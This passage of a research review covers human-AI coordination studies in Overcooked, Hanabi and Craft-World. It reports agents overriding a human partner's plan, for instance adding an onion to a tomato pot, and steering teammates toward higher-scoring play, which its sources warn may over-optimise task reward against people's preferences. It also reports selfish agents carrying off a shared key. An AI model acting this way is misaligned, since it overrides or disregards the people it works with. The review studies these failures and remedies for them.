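Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in Coordination Ring and 40 in Counter Circuit. The agent trained across kitchens scored higher than the fictitious co-play agent but lower than the E3T agent, both of which had the advantage of having practised in the test kitchen. People still rated the agent trained across kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating than the other two. It also collided with its human partners less often.

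Jha and colleagues think this agent's willingness to adapt may have lowered its score. If it steps aside for a person who is following a poor plan, the pair will deliver fewer soups than if the agent had kept to its own plan. A designer who looked only at the score would choose the E3T agent, even though the people who had to play with it would choose another.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

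Jha and colleagues also tried combining varied partners with varied kitchens but did not get good results. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, report good results from combining the two with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They first train several agents by self-play across many kitchens and save versions of each at different skill levels. A new agent then practises with these partners, again in many kitchens. It must also predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate what its partner will do. Without the prediction task, the agents did worse in cross-play.

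A separate foraging game showed why varied surroundings may not be enough. Two agents earned a reward only if they went to the same one of two goals. Agents trained with Jha and colleagues' method handled new goal positions, but when their partner was also new, their scores fell to about half those of CECP agents. Partners that can handle any goal positions can still fail if they have different habits for choosing between the goals.

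In Overcooked, CECP agents had the highest cross-play scores of the methods tested, both in the five original kitchens, which they had not seen in training, and in 100 other unseen ones. Zhang and colleagues then asked 73 people to play with six agents in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Teams with the CECP agent scored highest, and people rated it the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in the way. In the study by Jha and colleagues, no agent had led on both score and ratings.

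The agent's behaviour also depended on how skilled its partner was. In one situation, the nearer of two pots needed two more onions and the farther pot needed one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearer pot, where the partner was likely to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the farther pot and complete that soup itself.

This is the best combination of results so far, but people tested the agents in only two kitchens. In the 100 additional kitchens, every partner was an AI agent with the same kind of training. Zhang and colleagues also left out E3T, which in the earlier study with people had outscored the agent trained across kitchens. Their comparison of six agents therefore doesn't show which known method earns the most points with a human partner.

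All these kitchens also have the same recipe and let both cooks see everything, so neither has to tell the other anything. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to change this. Cooks see only what is near them, the recipe can change, and in some layouts only one cook can see which soup to make. Serving the wrong soup can lower the score. In one layout where partners have to work out a signal during the game, self-play agents averaged 194 with their own copies and −30 in cross-play. Also in cross-play, fictitious co-play agents, trained with a fairly small set of partners, averaged 23, and agents trained with extra starting states averaged −12. Zhang and colleagues name this benchmark as a possible next test but have not reported results on it.

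An agent may also adapt well to a partner's movements but pursue the wrong goal. Each of these methods trains an agent to earn a fixed reward for soups. Strouse and colleagues warn that fictitious co-play may produce poor partners if that reward does not match how people approach the task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a fictitious co-play agent that spoils a person's plan to make tomato soup.

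## Tomato soup in Overcooked: an agent that overrides its partner's plan

For *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Chao Yu, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues designed the two-ingredient Overcooked kitchen in which the tomato soup is spoiled. Three onions or three tomatoes make a soup worth 20 points, and a mixed soup is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 timesteps and onion soup in 20, but the tomatoes are so far away that onion soup earns more points per game.

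The agent in their example trained by fictitious co-play, with partners of varied habits and skill. A person who wants to make tomato soup then joins it:

1. The person fetches a tomato and puts it in an empty pot. The pot can still produce a soup worth 20 points.
2. The agent adds an onion to the same pot, as it would have done in training. No third ingredient can now make a valid soup, so the most the pot can earn falls from 20 points to zero.
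3. The pot starts cooking only when it holds three items, and the players can empty it only by taking out the finished soup. To use it again, they have to add another ingredient, wait, and carry away a worthless soup.

The onion is a bad move even by the official score. Before anyone used the pot, the person's preferred soup was different from the one that would score best. Once the pot held a tomato, tomato soup was the better choice by both measures.

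### Why more varied partners did not help

The agent's training partners all learned to maximise the official score, and all settled on onion soup. They could differ in their routes or speed, but more such partners would only have shown the agent more ways to make onion soup. A barely trained partner might pick up a tomato by accident, but it wouldn't keep doing so. The agent therefore had little chance to learn that a partner with a tomato would probably bring two more.

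This is partly the problem of unfamiliar states that Gessler and colleagues found in the onion-only kitchens. An agent that had practised with a tomato already in the pot could learn to add more, because nothing else would earn points at that stage. But if its partners still cooked onions whenever they had the choice, it would have no reason to leave an empty pot for a person bringing the first tomato.

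### Partners with hidden rewards

The remedy that Yu and colleagues propose is hidden-utility self-play (HSP). It trains some of the partners on rewards that differ from the official score. While such a partner is learning, it plays with an agent that maximises the official reward *R*<sub>t</sub>. The partner maximises a hidden reward *R*<sub>w</sub>, which the agent never sees. Let *J*(*a*, *w* | *R*) be the expected total of reward *R* when the agent follows policy *a* and the partner follows policy *w*. Training looks for a pair of policies that satisfies two conditions:

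*J*(*a*, *w* | *R*<sub>t</sub>) ≥ *J*(*a*′, *w* | *R*<sub>t</sub>) for every other agent policy *a*′

*J*(*a*, *w* | *R*<sub>w</sub>) ≥ *J*(*a*, *w*′ | *R*<sub>w</sub>) for every other partner policy *w*′

In other words, neither player can do better by its own standard if only that player changes.

The hidden reward is a weighted sum of events, such as picking up a dish or putting an onion in a pot, and a program draws the weights at random. Suppose a partner gets 10 points for each tomato it puts in a pot, loses 10 for each onion, and still gets 20 for a delivered soup. If it adds all three ingredients itself, it nets 50 points for a tomato soup and −10 for an onion soup, so it will learn to make the longer walk for tomatoes.

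Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners in this way and kept the 18 whose behaviour differed most. They then trained the final agent with those 18 and another 18 partners trained on the official score. The agent has a memory of the game so far, which lets it adjust to what its partner seems to be doing.

The final agent still maximises the official score. When a partner insists on tomatoes, the agent brings them because that is how the pair earns points. If a person wanted to lay out all the dishes before cooking, the agent would have no reason to help unless helping led to more soup.

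The researchers also gave the agents extra incentives in this kitchen. During training, an agent earned 10 extra points for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and its partner wasn't already carrying one. It lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These incentives, which shrank by half during training, encouraged agents to join a tomato plan but discouraged them from starting one. The agents trained by other methods had the same incentives and still failed. Yu and colleagues do not report whether HSP would have worked without the incentives.

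### What happened with scripts and with people

With the human proxies from earlier research, HSP did somewhat better than the other methods in Asymmetric Advantages and about as well as the best of them in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. But these proxies had learned only in onion kitchens, so Yu and colleagues could not use them to test the remedy for the tomato problem. They therefore wrote simple scripted partners with strong preferences. They also recruited 60 people, 12 for each of five kitchens, and more than 90% of them had never played Overcooked.

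The table gives the results for the tomato kitchen. MEP and TrajDiv are two other methods that train an agent with varied partners, and those partners all maximise the official score.

| | Fictitious co-play | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with a script that only adds tomatoes | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| Score with a script that adds tomatoes and delivers soup | 177.9 | 180.4 | 164.8 | 234.6 |
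| Score with people, agent in position 1 | 351.3 | 341.9 | 327.1 | 331.6 |
| Score with people, agent in position 2 | 320.5 | 313.9 | 316.0 | 305.9 |
| Wrong ingredients the agent added to a tomato pot, per game with people | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Tomatoes the agent added to a tomato pot, per game with people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

When paired with the script that only adds tomatoes, the HSP agent scored the equivalent of about 14 soups per game, while the other agents averaged roughly one. The advantage disappeared when the agents played with people. HSP teams scored 15 to 20 points less than fictitious co-play teams, a difference of up to one soup, but scores varied so much from game to game that this may mean little.

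One likely reason is that the researchers had told people to score as highly as possible in these games, which gave them an incentive to cook onions. Even the worst agent spoiled a tomato pot only about twice in five games. Before the scored games, people had played freely with each agent and ranked the agents by helpfulness. According to Yu and colleagues, participants in the tomato kitchen commonly agreed that HSP was the best partner.

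HSP also raised the score in a kitchen with three kinds of soup, to 383 points compared with 324 for the next-best method. People there often wanted to use a middle pot that the other agents tended to ignore.

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) independently compared HSP with four other methods in games with people. HSP ranked first in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring. Onions are the only ingredient in both kitchens, so the comparison doesn't show whether HSP handles a disagreement over ingredients.

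Wang and colleagues also use event-based rewards to create partners for testing, but they always include the official score in the partner's reward so that the partner will not sabotage the game. Yu and colleagues allow the weight on completed orders to be zero, and some of their partners can earn points for ruining a pot. Leaving out the score covers people who do not care about it, but it may also produce partners that behave like no real person. In both methods, the designer has to list the events, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a list may miss what real partners care about.

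### Steering a team of three

HSP trains an agent to go along with a wider range of partners. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) instead train an agent to move its team toward ways of working that have scored well before. They call the method influence-based team steering and test it in teams of two and three.

Five teams of AI agents first learn to cook by self-play. Each agent earns points for the task and a reward for influencing its teammates. The training program picks the action that should change the kitchen most, such as picking up an onion. It then estimates how much the agent's last move raised the chance that a teammate will take this action within four timesteps. For example, if putting an onion within reach raises that chance from 20% to 50% for one teammate and doesn't change it for the other, the average influence is 0.15.

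Giving agents a simpler reward, a bonus for every item they handed over, made them score worse. In a three-agent kitchen called Pipeline, they averaged 48 points, compared with 105 for agents with no bonus and 156 for agents rewarded for influence. Some agents with the handover bonus just passed items back and forth.

A second model then learns to compare the last 20 timesteps of a game with the play of the five teams. It gives a probability *p*<sub>m</sub> that the current game resembles team *m*, and each team has a quality score *S*<sub>m</sub> between 0 and 1. The estimated quality of the current game is

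*Q* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*S*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>5</sub>*S*<sub>5</sub>.

During training, the final agent earns task points plus half of any rise in *Q* over the next ten timesteps. Suppose there were only two teams, with quality scores of 1 and 0.4. If the probability of the better team rises from 0.3 to 0.6, *Q* goes from 0.58 to 0.76 and the agent earns a bonus of 0.09.

The quality score depends only on how well a team performed the task. If this method were used in the tomato kitchen, a game with a tomato lover might look like one played by a low-scoring team, and the agent would earn a bonus for drawing the person toward onions. Sheng and Paleja did not test this, because all their kitchens serve onion soup.

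Their study with people had 30 participants. Ten played alone with an AI teammate and 20 played in pairs with one. Everybody tried three agents in three kitchens, and nobody was allowed to talk. The researchers compared their agent with MEP and with GAMMA, which trains with partners produced by a generative model. They report a significant advantage in four of 12 comparisons:

| Kitchen and team | Steering agent | MEP | GAMMA |
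|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

This is reasonable evidence that steering can raise the score when a soup needs a long chain of cooperation, but weaker evidence that people want to be steered. The questionnaire covered trust, satisfaction and whether players had to adjust to their teammates, but not whether the agent had interfered with something they wanted to do. In teams of three, people still trusted the other person more than any of the agents.

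Sheng and Paleja warn that a poorly aligned agent could disrupt coordination between the people on a team or "over-optimize for task reward at the expense of user preferences". They recommend evaluating agents with data on human preferences before using them in real settings. It is also harder to decide whose preferences should count on a larger team, since two people may want different soups and helping one may take control away from the other.

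### Is the person simply playing badly?

A defender of the original agent could say that it did nothing wrong. The players' job is to score points, onion soup scores more, and a person who cooks tomatoes is making a mistake that a good teammate should not encourage.

The mathematics of HSP cannot rule this out. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it a best response to the other player. The proof works backwards from the behaviour to a reward that fits it, so it also applies to a player who keeps walking into a wall. Many different rewards can fit the same behaviour. A hidden reward that explains a player's use of tomatoes is therefore not evidence that the player likes tomatoes.

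A beginner could plausibly choose tomato soup by mistake, noticing that it cooks in half the time but overlooking the extra walking. This player wants points and would probably welcome a correction. Someone who dislikes onions would make the same moves at first but would not want to be corrected.

But the objection does not justify adding an onion to the tomato pot. Even if the person chose the slower soup by mistake, the onion means the soup earns nothing instead of 20 points. The objection is stronger against an agent that helps with tomato soup all game without letting the person know that onions would be faster.

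There is also some evidence that people knowingly give up points for other things. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) paid 116 people for each dish they delivered in Overcooked with an AI partner. The agent had trained with varying rewards for adding onions and delivering dishes, much like the hidden rewards in HSP, but here the person could set each one to "encourage", "neutral" or "discourage". People also played with partners whose settings they could see but not change, and with partners whose settings were hidden.

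For a final round, people were most likely to choose the partner they could control. They also rated it more effective and enjoyable than the others after the researchers accounted for the score. In three of the five kitchens, they favoured encouraging one behaviour and discouraging the other, even though other settings had an equal or higher average score. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as some indication that people value a predictable partner. The evidence is not conclusive, because people had played only three rounds with the controls in each kitchen and may not have known which settings scored best.

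### When to follow and when to ask

An agent should generally follow a person's preference, even if it leads to a worse result, when that person understands the downside and is the one affected. Someone playing for fun can make tomato soup all evening. But if a teammate is paid per soup, the choice affects that teammate too, so the agent has a reason to question it. It has a stronger reason when the harm would be serious or hard to undo.

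When an agent cannot tell whether its partner's plan is a preference or a mistake, it can ask. Let *c* be the points lost by following the plan, *p* the chance that the partner would change it after hearing about the loss, and *q* the points lost by stopping to ask. Asking saves *pc* points on average, so it is worthwhile when *pc* > *q*. If using tomatoes loses the team 40 points over a game and asking loses 5, the agent should ask when *p* is above one in eight. Once the partner has confirmed the plan, *p* is close to zero and asking again wastes time.

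The agents in these kitchens can't ask what a person wants. Controls like those McDonald and Gonzalez tested let the person say so in advance. But people rated an agent lower when it seemed to depart from its settings, and their ratings of how effective and enjoyable it was fell further when they had chosen those settings themselves.

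## Hanabi: what people think of a learned partner

Partners in the cooperative card game Hanabi can communicate only through short hints, so they have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Agents trained by self-play develop private meanings for hints, which a person is likely to misread. A training method called Other-Play removes many of these private meanings and raises scores with people. But people who played with both an Other-Play agent and a rule-based agent strongly preferred the rule-based one, although their scores with the two did not differ significantly.

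### How a hint goes wrong

Hanabi's deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards and can see only their partner's. Together they build a pile for each colour, from 1 up to 5, and earn a point for every card they place correctly, so a perfect score is 25.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight hints and can regain them, mainly by discarding. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends when no lives are left. Some researchers score such a game as zero, while others let the team keep its points.

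People who play Hanabi develop conventions to get more out of each hint. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* (2020) gives two examples: a hint should point to a playable card if possible, and players should discard their oldest unidentified card first.

Self-play agents develop conventions too. In *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Jakob Foerster and colleagues describe an agent that averaged 24.17 points when playing with a copy of itself. When the agent hinted "red" or "yellow", the partner played its own newest card next in over 80% of cases. David Wu, who wrote a rule-based Hanabi program, studied the agent's games and noted that these hints referred to the newest card even when a different card had the hinted color.

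Suppose this agent joins a person at the start of a game, when every pile is empty. The person holds a red 4, and their newest card is a blue 1.

1. The agent hints "red", which points to the red 4. By its own convention, this means that the newest card is playable.
2. A copy of the agent would now play the blue 1 and earn a point.
3. The person assumes that the hint points to a playable card, which would have to be a red 1. They play it, and the team loses a life and one of its two red 4s.

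The hint was true, and both players followed a sensible convention. Wu thought the agent's early-game conventions were far more efficient than the ones people naturally use, and that most of its hints were explainable. But a person has no chance to learn these conventions before the first mistake. The agent also discarded its newest card by default, whereas people habitually discard their oldest, so a person trying to protect a valuable card in the agent's hand might protect the wrong one.

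Other learned agents have the same difficulty. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that agents from separate training runs scored just above zero when paired with each other.

### Training without arbitrary labels

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain their remedy with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever without talking. If they choose the same one, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A self-play agent learns to pull one of the nine, because its copy will pull the same one. Two agents trained separately will match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would score higher by both choosing the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

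Let *J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *π*<sub>2</sub>) be the expected score when the players follow policies *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>2</sub>. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest *J*. Other-Play instead maximises

E<sub>*φ*</sub>[*J*(*π*<sub>1</sub>, *φ*(*π*<sub>2</sub>))],

where *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged, and E<sub>*φ*</sub> is the average over all such relabellings. In the lever game, *φ* shuffles the nine identical levers. If both policies choose the third lever, the relabelled partner pulls it only one time in nine, so the average is again 0.11. Shuffling does not affect the 0.9 lever, so two policies that choose it still earn 0.9.

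In Hanabi, the relabellings are the 120 ways to rearrange the five colours. During training, a card that is red for one player may be blue for the other, so a signal that gives red a special meaning reaches the partner as red only one time in five. Conventions based on which cards a hint points to still work.

Other-Play does not remove every private signal. Hu and colleagues found an agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that still works when the colours are rearranged.

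They added Other-Play to an existing self-play method called SAD. They also tested it with an extra task in which the agent learns to predict whether its cards are playable or safe to discard. The table shows average scores:

| Training | With its own copy | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD and Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
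| SAD, card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

As in Overcooked, agents could score highly with copies of themselves and still fail with other partners. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than Other-Play alone, perhaps because it encourages agents to rely on the hints' literal meaning.

Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with separately trained agents of the same design, so its good score with other agents did not predict how it would do with people. The researchers measured only scores, not what people thought of the agents.

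### What people thought of the agent

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a program whose handwritten rules include common human conventions, and asked people for their opinions of both. They expected people to score higher with the Other-Play agent and to prefer it, because it was trained to play with unfamiliar partners.

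Twenty-nine adults played a practice game and then three games with each agent. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants which agent they were playing with. Participants rated the agent and the team after every game, and compared the two agents at the end. Each received a $10 gift card, and the highest scorer received another $50.

The scores did not differ significantly between the agents (*p* = .709), but a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference. Individual results varied widely. One participant's total over three games was 57 points higher with SmartBot than with Other-Play, while the next four largest differences all favoured Other-Play.

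In the final comparison, participants significantly favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more and found it more reliable. They also thought it was the better player, understood the game better and understood them better, and they felt they understood it better. Only mental workload showed no clear difference. A news story from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, says that all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot, but the paper supports only a strong preference on average.

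Opinion and score diverged widely for four participants. Three of them had reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and the fourth had the highest total across both agents.

| Participant | Total with Other-Play | Total with SmartBot | Agent they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | SmartBot |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | SmartBot |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | SmartBot |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | SmartBot |

Participants 6, 19 and 20 preferred SmartBot as strongly as the scale allowed. Scores generally rose with practice, but practice cannot explain most of these differences, because everyone except participant 19 played with Other-Play first.

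The comments suggest why people disliked the agent. After it ignored several hints, one participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." According to the laboratory's story, another called SmartBot dumb but workable, and said Other-Play seemed to know the rules but did not play like part of a team.

### Why experienced players disliked it more

Siu and colleagues divided the participants by self-rated experience into 19 experts and 10 novices. The two groups rated SmartBot similarly, but experts rated Other-Play lower than novices did on all five statements the researchers compared, which covered teamwork, comfort, the team's play and whether the player and the agent understood each other. Novices rated the two agents about the same.

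Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, which is less useful with an unpredictable partner. This fits the red hint example, where an experienced player would see an instruction to play the card, while a beginner with no convention might see only a fact about it. However, the groups were small, and nearly two-thirds of participants counted as experts. A group with more beginners might have shown a weaker preference for SmartBot.

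An agent's training may matter as much as its partner's experience. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes agents built with data from human games. When paired with a wide range of strangers, they outscored human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. The agents tended to outscore the experts when playing with less experienced partners, while the experts did better with one another. This pattern is tentative because each group played few games.

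### Is dislike a team failure?

The defence of the agent that spoiled the tomato soup was that the players' job is to score points. The same defence applies to the Other-Play agent, whose partners were unhappy but did not score measurably worse. People can also misjudge an unusual move. When the program AlphaGo beat a leading Go player in 2016, commentators took one of its best moves for a mistake.

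But dislike changed how people played. Siu and colleagues report that low mental workload with Other-Play often meant that a frustrated participant had given up on working with it. Judging by the workload ratings alone, someone might have thought the agent was easy to work with. Six short games could not show what would happen over months, when people could stop giving the agent information or refuse to use it. They also point out that experts, who gave up more often, would be important users of such systems in practice.

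People who dislike the agent they play with are worse off even when the score stays the same, and the team fails when they stop cooperating. If they dislike the agent because they cannot predict it, they may also be unable to tell when it has made a real mistake.

### One agent of each kind is not enough

The 2021 study compared one learned agent, Other-Play, with one rule-based agent, SmartBot, so it could not show that people dislike learned agents in general. Only SmartBot started with human conventions, which may have mattered more than whether the agent had learned its policy.

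A larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), supports this interpretation. In it, 241 people each played with two of eight agents. Some of the highest teamwork ratings went to agents trained by Off-Belief Learning. At its first level, this method produces an agent that relies on the literal information in the game and reads no hidden meaning into its partner's moves. Each later level learns to play with the level before it. People preferred these agents to rule-based ones, even though the agents had learned without human data.

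Participants in the new study rated SmartBot and Other-Play similarly. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports the earlier result, but in 2021 people clearly preferred SmartBot. The new participants may have been less experienced, or the difference may have been easier to notice in the earlier study, where everyone compared the same two agents.

Scores again predicted opinion only weakly, even though participants now earned a dollar for each point of their average score. The correlation between a team's score and its teamwork rating was 0.20 excluding an agent that moved at random, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other kinds of AI agents was not significantly related to its ratings.

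Participants could also press a button when a move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card the agent already had enough information to know was unplayable. Siu and colleagues propose training agents to avoid moves that look irrational to a partner. But in games between AI agents, Other-Play played a card it could have known was unplayable on 1.2% of its moves, and two of the Off-Belief agents did so on 1.0%, so this mistake probably explains only a little of the difference in ratings.

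### Human proxies and language models

Testing with hundreds of people is slow, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built AI agents to stand in for human Hanabi players. They trained these proxies to imitate the play in more than 147,000 games from an online Hanabi community, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from the human style. In two-player games, the proxies' first choice matched the human player's move 63% of the time.

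The table shows how several agents scored with the two-player proxies. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Trained with a clone of human play | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the community's conventions described | 9.91 | 0 |
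| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 |

Other-Play's median is well above its mean, which suggests that it usually cooperated well but sometimes lost all its points. DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, scored zero in at least half of its two-player games. With three players, it averaged more than 14 points and outscored the other agents tested, which did not include Off-Belief Learning. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games in each test, compared with 1,000 for the others.

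The proxies cannot replace a study like the one at Lincoln Laboratory. Their makers have not yet tested them in games with people, and all of them learned from players who follow one community's conventions. Siu and colleagues note that agents trained on human games probably do not capture how a loss of trust changes a person's effort or strategy. A proxy may therefore keep giving hints to a partner after a person would have given up on them.

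*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) evaluates 17 newer language models in games of Hanabi for two to five players. Fine-tuning a small open model on Hanabi data raised its score to the level of strong commercial reasoning models. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a miniature version of Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe alternative, similar to the choice in the lever game. Neither test can replace asking people what they think of a language model as a partner.

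*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) is a more recent study but used older kinds of agents. Its 94 participants each played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one. The 2021 study had no human partner for comparison, so it could not show how much of the frustration came from the agent and how much people would feel playing Hanabi with any stranger.

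## Craft-World: an agent that leaves the workshop worse for the next worker

In Overcooked and Hanabi, an agent and its partner work at the same time, but an agent can also cause trouble for somebody who arrives after it has finished. In *Be Considerate*, Parand Alizadeh Alamdari, Toryn Klassen and colleagues study this problem in a simulated workshop called Craft-World. When an agent's reward covers only its own work, it leaves with the workshop's only key, and the next worker cannot do the job. The researchers fix this by adding to the agent's reward an estimate of how well the next worker will do. This works in the simulation, but it requires the agent to know what the next worker needs.

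### One key for two workers

Craft-World is a small grid where workers make things such as boxes and bird houses. They fetch tools from a shed, collect materials and take everything to a factory. The factory is locked, and its only key has two storage places.

In the main experiment, two workers enter through the same door, one after the other, and each has to make a box using wood, a hammer and the key. Every action loses the worker one point. After making its box, the agent can leave the key in either storage place or carry it out of the building. An agent that pushes a box into a corner shows the same indifference, but here it harms a particular worker.

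### A reward that includes the next worker

The researchers make the agent's reward depend partly on how it leaves the workshop. Until the last step, the agent receives *α*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub>, where *r*<sub>1</sub> is its ordinary reward. On the step that takes it to a final state *s*′, it receives

*α*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *γα*<sub>2</sub>*F*(*s*′).

*F*(*s*′) estimates the value of that state to others, meaning the total reward they can expect from then on. If the next worker loses a point per step and needs 20 steps, the value is −20. A discount factor *γ* below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The researchers call the weights *α*<sub>1</sub> and *α*<sub>2</sub> "caring coefficients". The agent has its original selfish reward when *α*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *α*<sub>2</sub> = 0, and it ignores its own costs when *α*<sub>1</sub> = 0.

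In this constructed example, both weights are 1 and there is no discounting:

| Where the agent leaves the key | Agent's own reward | Next worker's value | Considerate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad place | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Good place | −12 | −8 | −20 |

A selfish agent chooses the bad place because its value is −10, compared with −12 for the good one. For a considerate agent, the bad place is worth −30 and the good place −20, so it chooses the good place. It loses two points itself but saves the next worker 12, so it would make the same choice at any *α*<sub>2</sub> above 1/6.

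### Average, worst case and losses only

The agent may not know who will come next or what they will want. The researchers therefore give it a list of possible value functions *V*, each with a probability P(*V*), and they define *F* in three ways:

- The average: the sum of P(*V*) × *V*(*s*′) over the list.
- The worst case: the lowest *V*(*s*′) of any value function with a probability above zero.
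- Losses only: the sum of P(*V*) × min(*V*(*s*′), *V*(*s*<sub>0</sub>)), where *s*<sub>0</sub> is the state in which the agent found the workshop.

A choice that is best on average can be bad for a few people. Suppose that with the key on a high shelf, nine in ten workers would need 8 steps to finish and the tenth would need 40. With the key on a low shelf, everybody would need 14. The high shelf has the lower average, 11.2 steps, but its worst case is 40 steps rather than 14.

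The losses-only version gives the agent no credit for improving things. Suppose the agent in the first example could also put the key back, losing 11 points, and the next worker would then need 15 steps. The average version still favours the good place, which scores −20, over putting the key back, which scores −26. Under losses only, the next worker's 8 steps count as 15, so the good place scores −27 and the agent puts the key back for −26.

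The researchers found a similar split in a grid where six agents wanted to play with the same doll. When the agent considered the average effect on the others, it left the doll near most of them. When it considered the worst case, it shortened the longest walk to the doll. When it considered only losses, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of them.

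### What the trained agents did

The researchers trained the agent 700 times with the average version, raising *α*<sub>2</sub> from 0 to 7 in small increments. At a weight of 0, the agent took the key out of the building. At slightly higher weights, it returned the key on its way to the exit, which reduced its own reward only a little and helped the next worker a lot. At still higher weights, it carried spare materials to the factory, although it lost 12 points by leaving extra wood there, and put the key near the door where the next worker would come in. By then the average reward of the two workers had fallen, because the agent gave up more than the next worker gained.

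They also let both workers use the workshop at once. In this version, the agent receives its own reward plus *α*<sub>2</sub> times the other worker's expected reward at every step. The other worker follows a fixed routine and loses 100 points if it never gets the key.

| *α*<sub>2</sub> | Agent | Other worker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
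| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The agent loses one point by returning the key, and the other worker gains 90, which explains the threshold of 1/90. Above 1, the agent waits and lets the other worker use the key first. This moves eight points from the agent to the other worker without improving the total.

The agent returns the key at such a low weight only because of the 100-point penalty for an unfinished job. Without that penalty, the other worker would lose 23 points by failing to make a box and 33 by making one. A designer who forgot to include the penalty could therefore raise *α*<sub>2</sub> to any value, and the agent would still keep the key.

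### Earlier measures protected the agent's own options

Researchers had already tried to prevent side effects without listing them one by one. Their methods penalize the agent for its impact on its surroundings, and they differ in how they measure it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state with a baseline, such as the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be a number from 0 to 1 that is higher when the agent can get from state *x* to state *y* more easily. If *b* is the baseline and *s* the current state, the penalty is the average over all states *y* of

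max(*R*(*b*; *y*) − *R*(*s*; *y*), 0).

In the box test, pushing the box into a corner puts more states out of reach than pushing it sideways, so it gets a larger penalty. A simpler rule that penalises the agent only when it cannot return to the baseline fails the test because it gives both routes the full penalty. Even after pushing the box sideways, the agent ends up on the other side of it and cannot restore the original arrangement exactly.

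The choice of baseline also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent resists changes that other people make, as Amodei and colleagues warned. Using a world where the agent never acted as the baseline avoids this problem, but then an agent rewarded for saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt will collect the reward and put the vase back, because it would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment and looking ahead for delayed effects.

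Attainable utility preservation uses the same comparison but a different measure of impact. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them. Let *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) be the total the agent could earn under extra reward *i* if it first took action *a*, and let ∅ mean doing nothing. The agent's reward for action *a* becomes

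*R*(*a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(∅)| / Σ*Q*<sub>i</sub>(∅),

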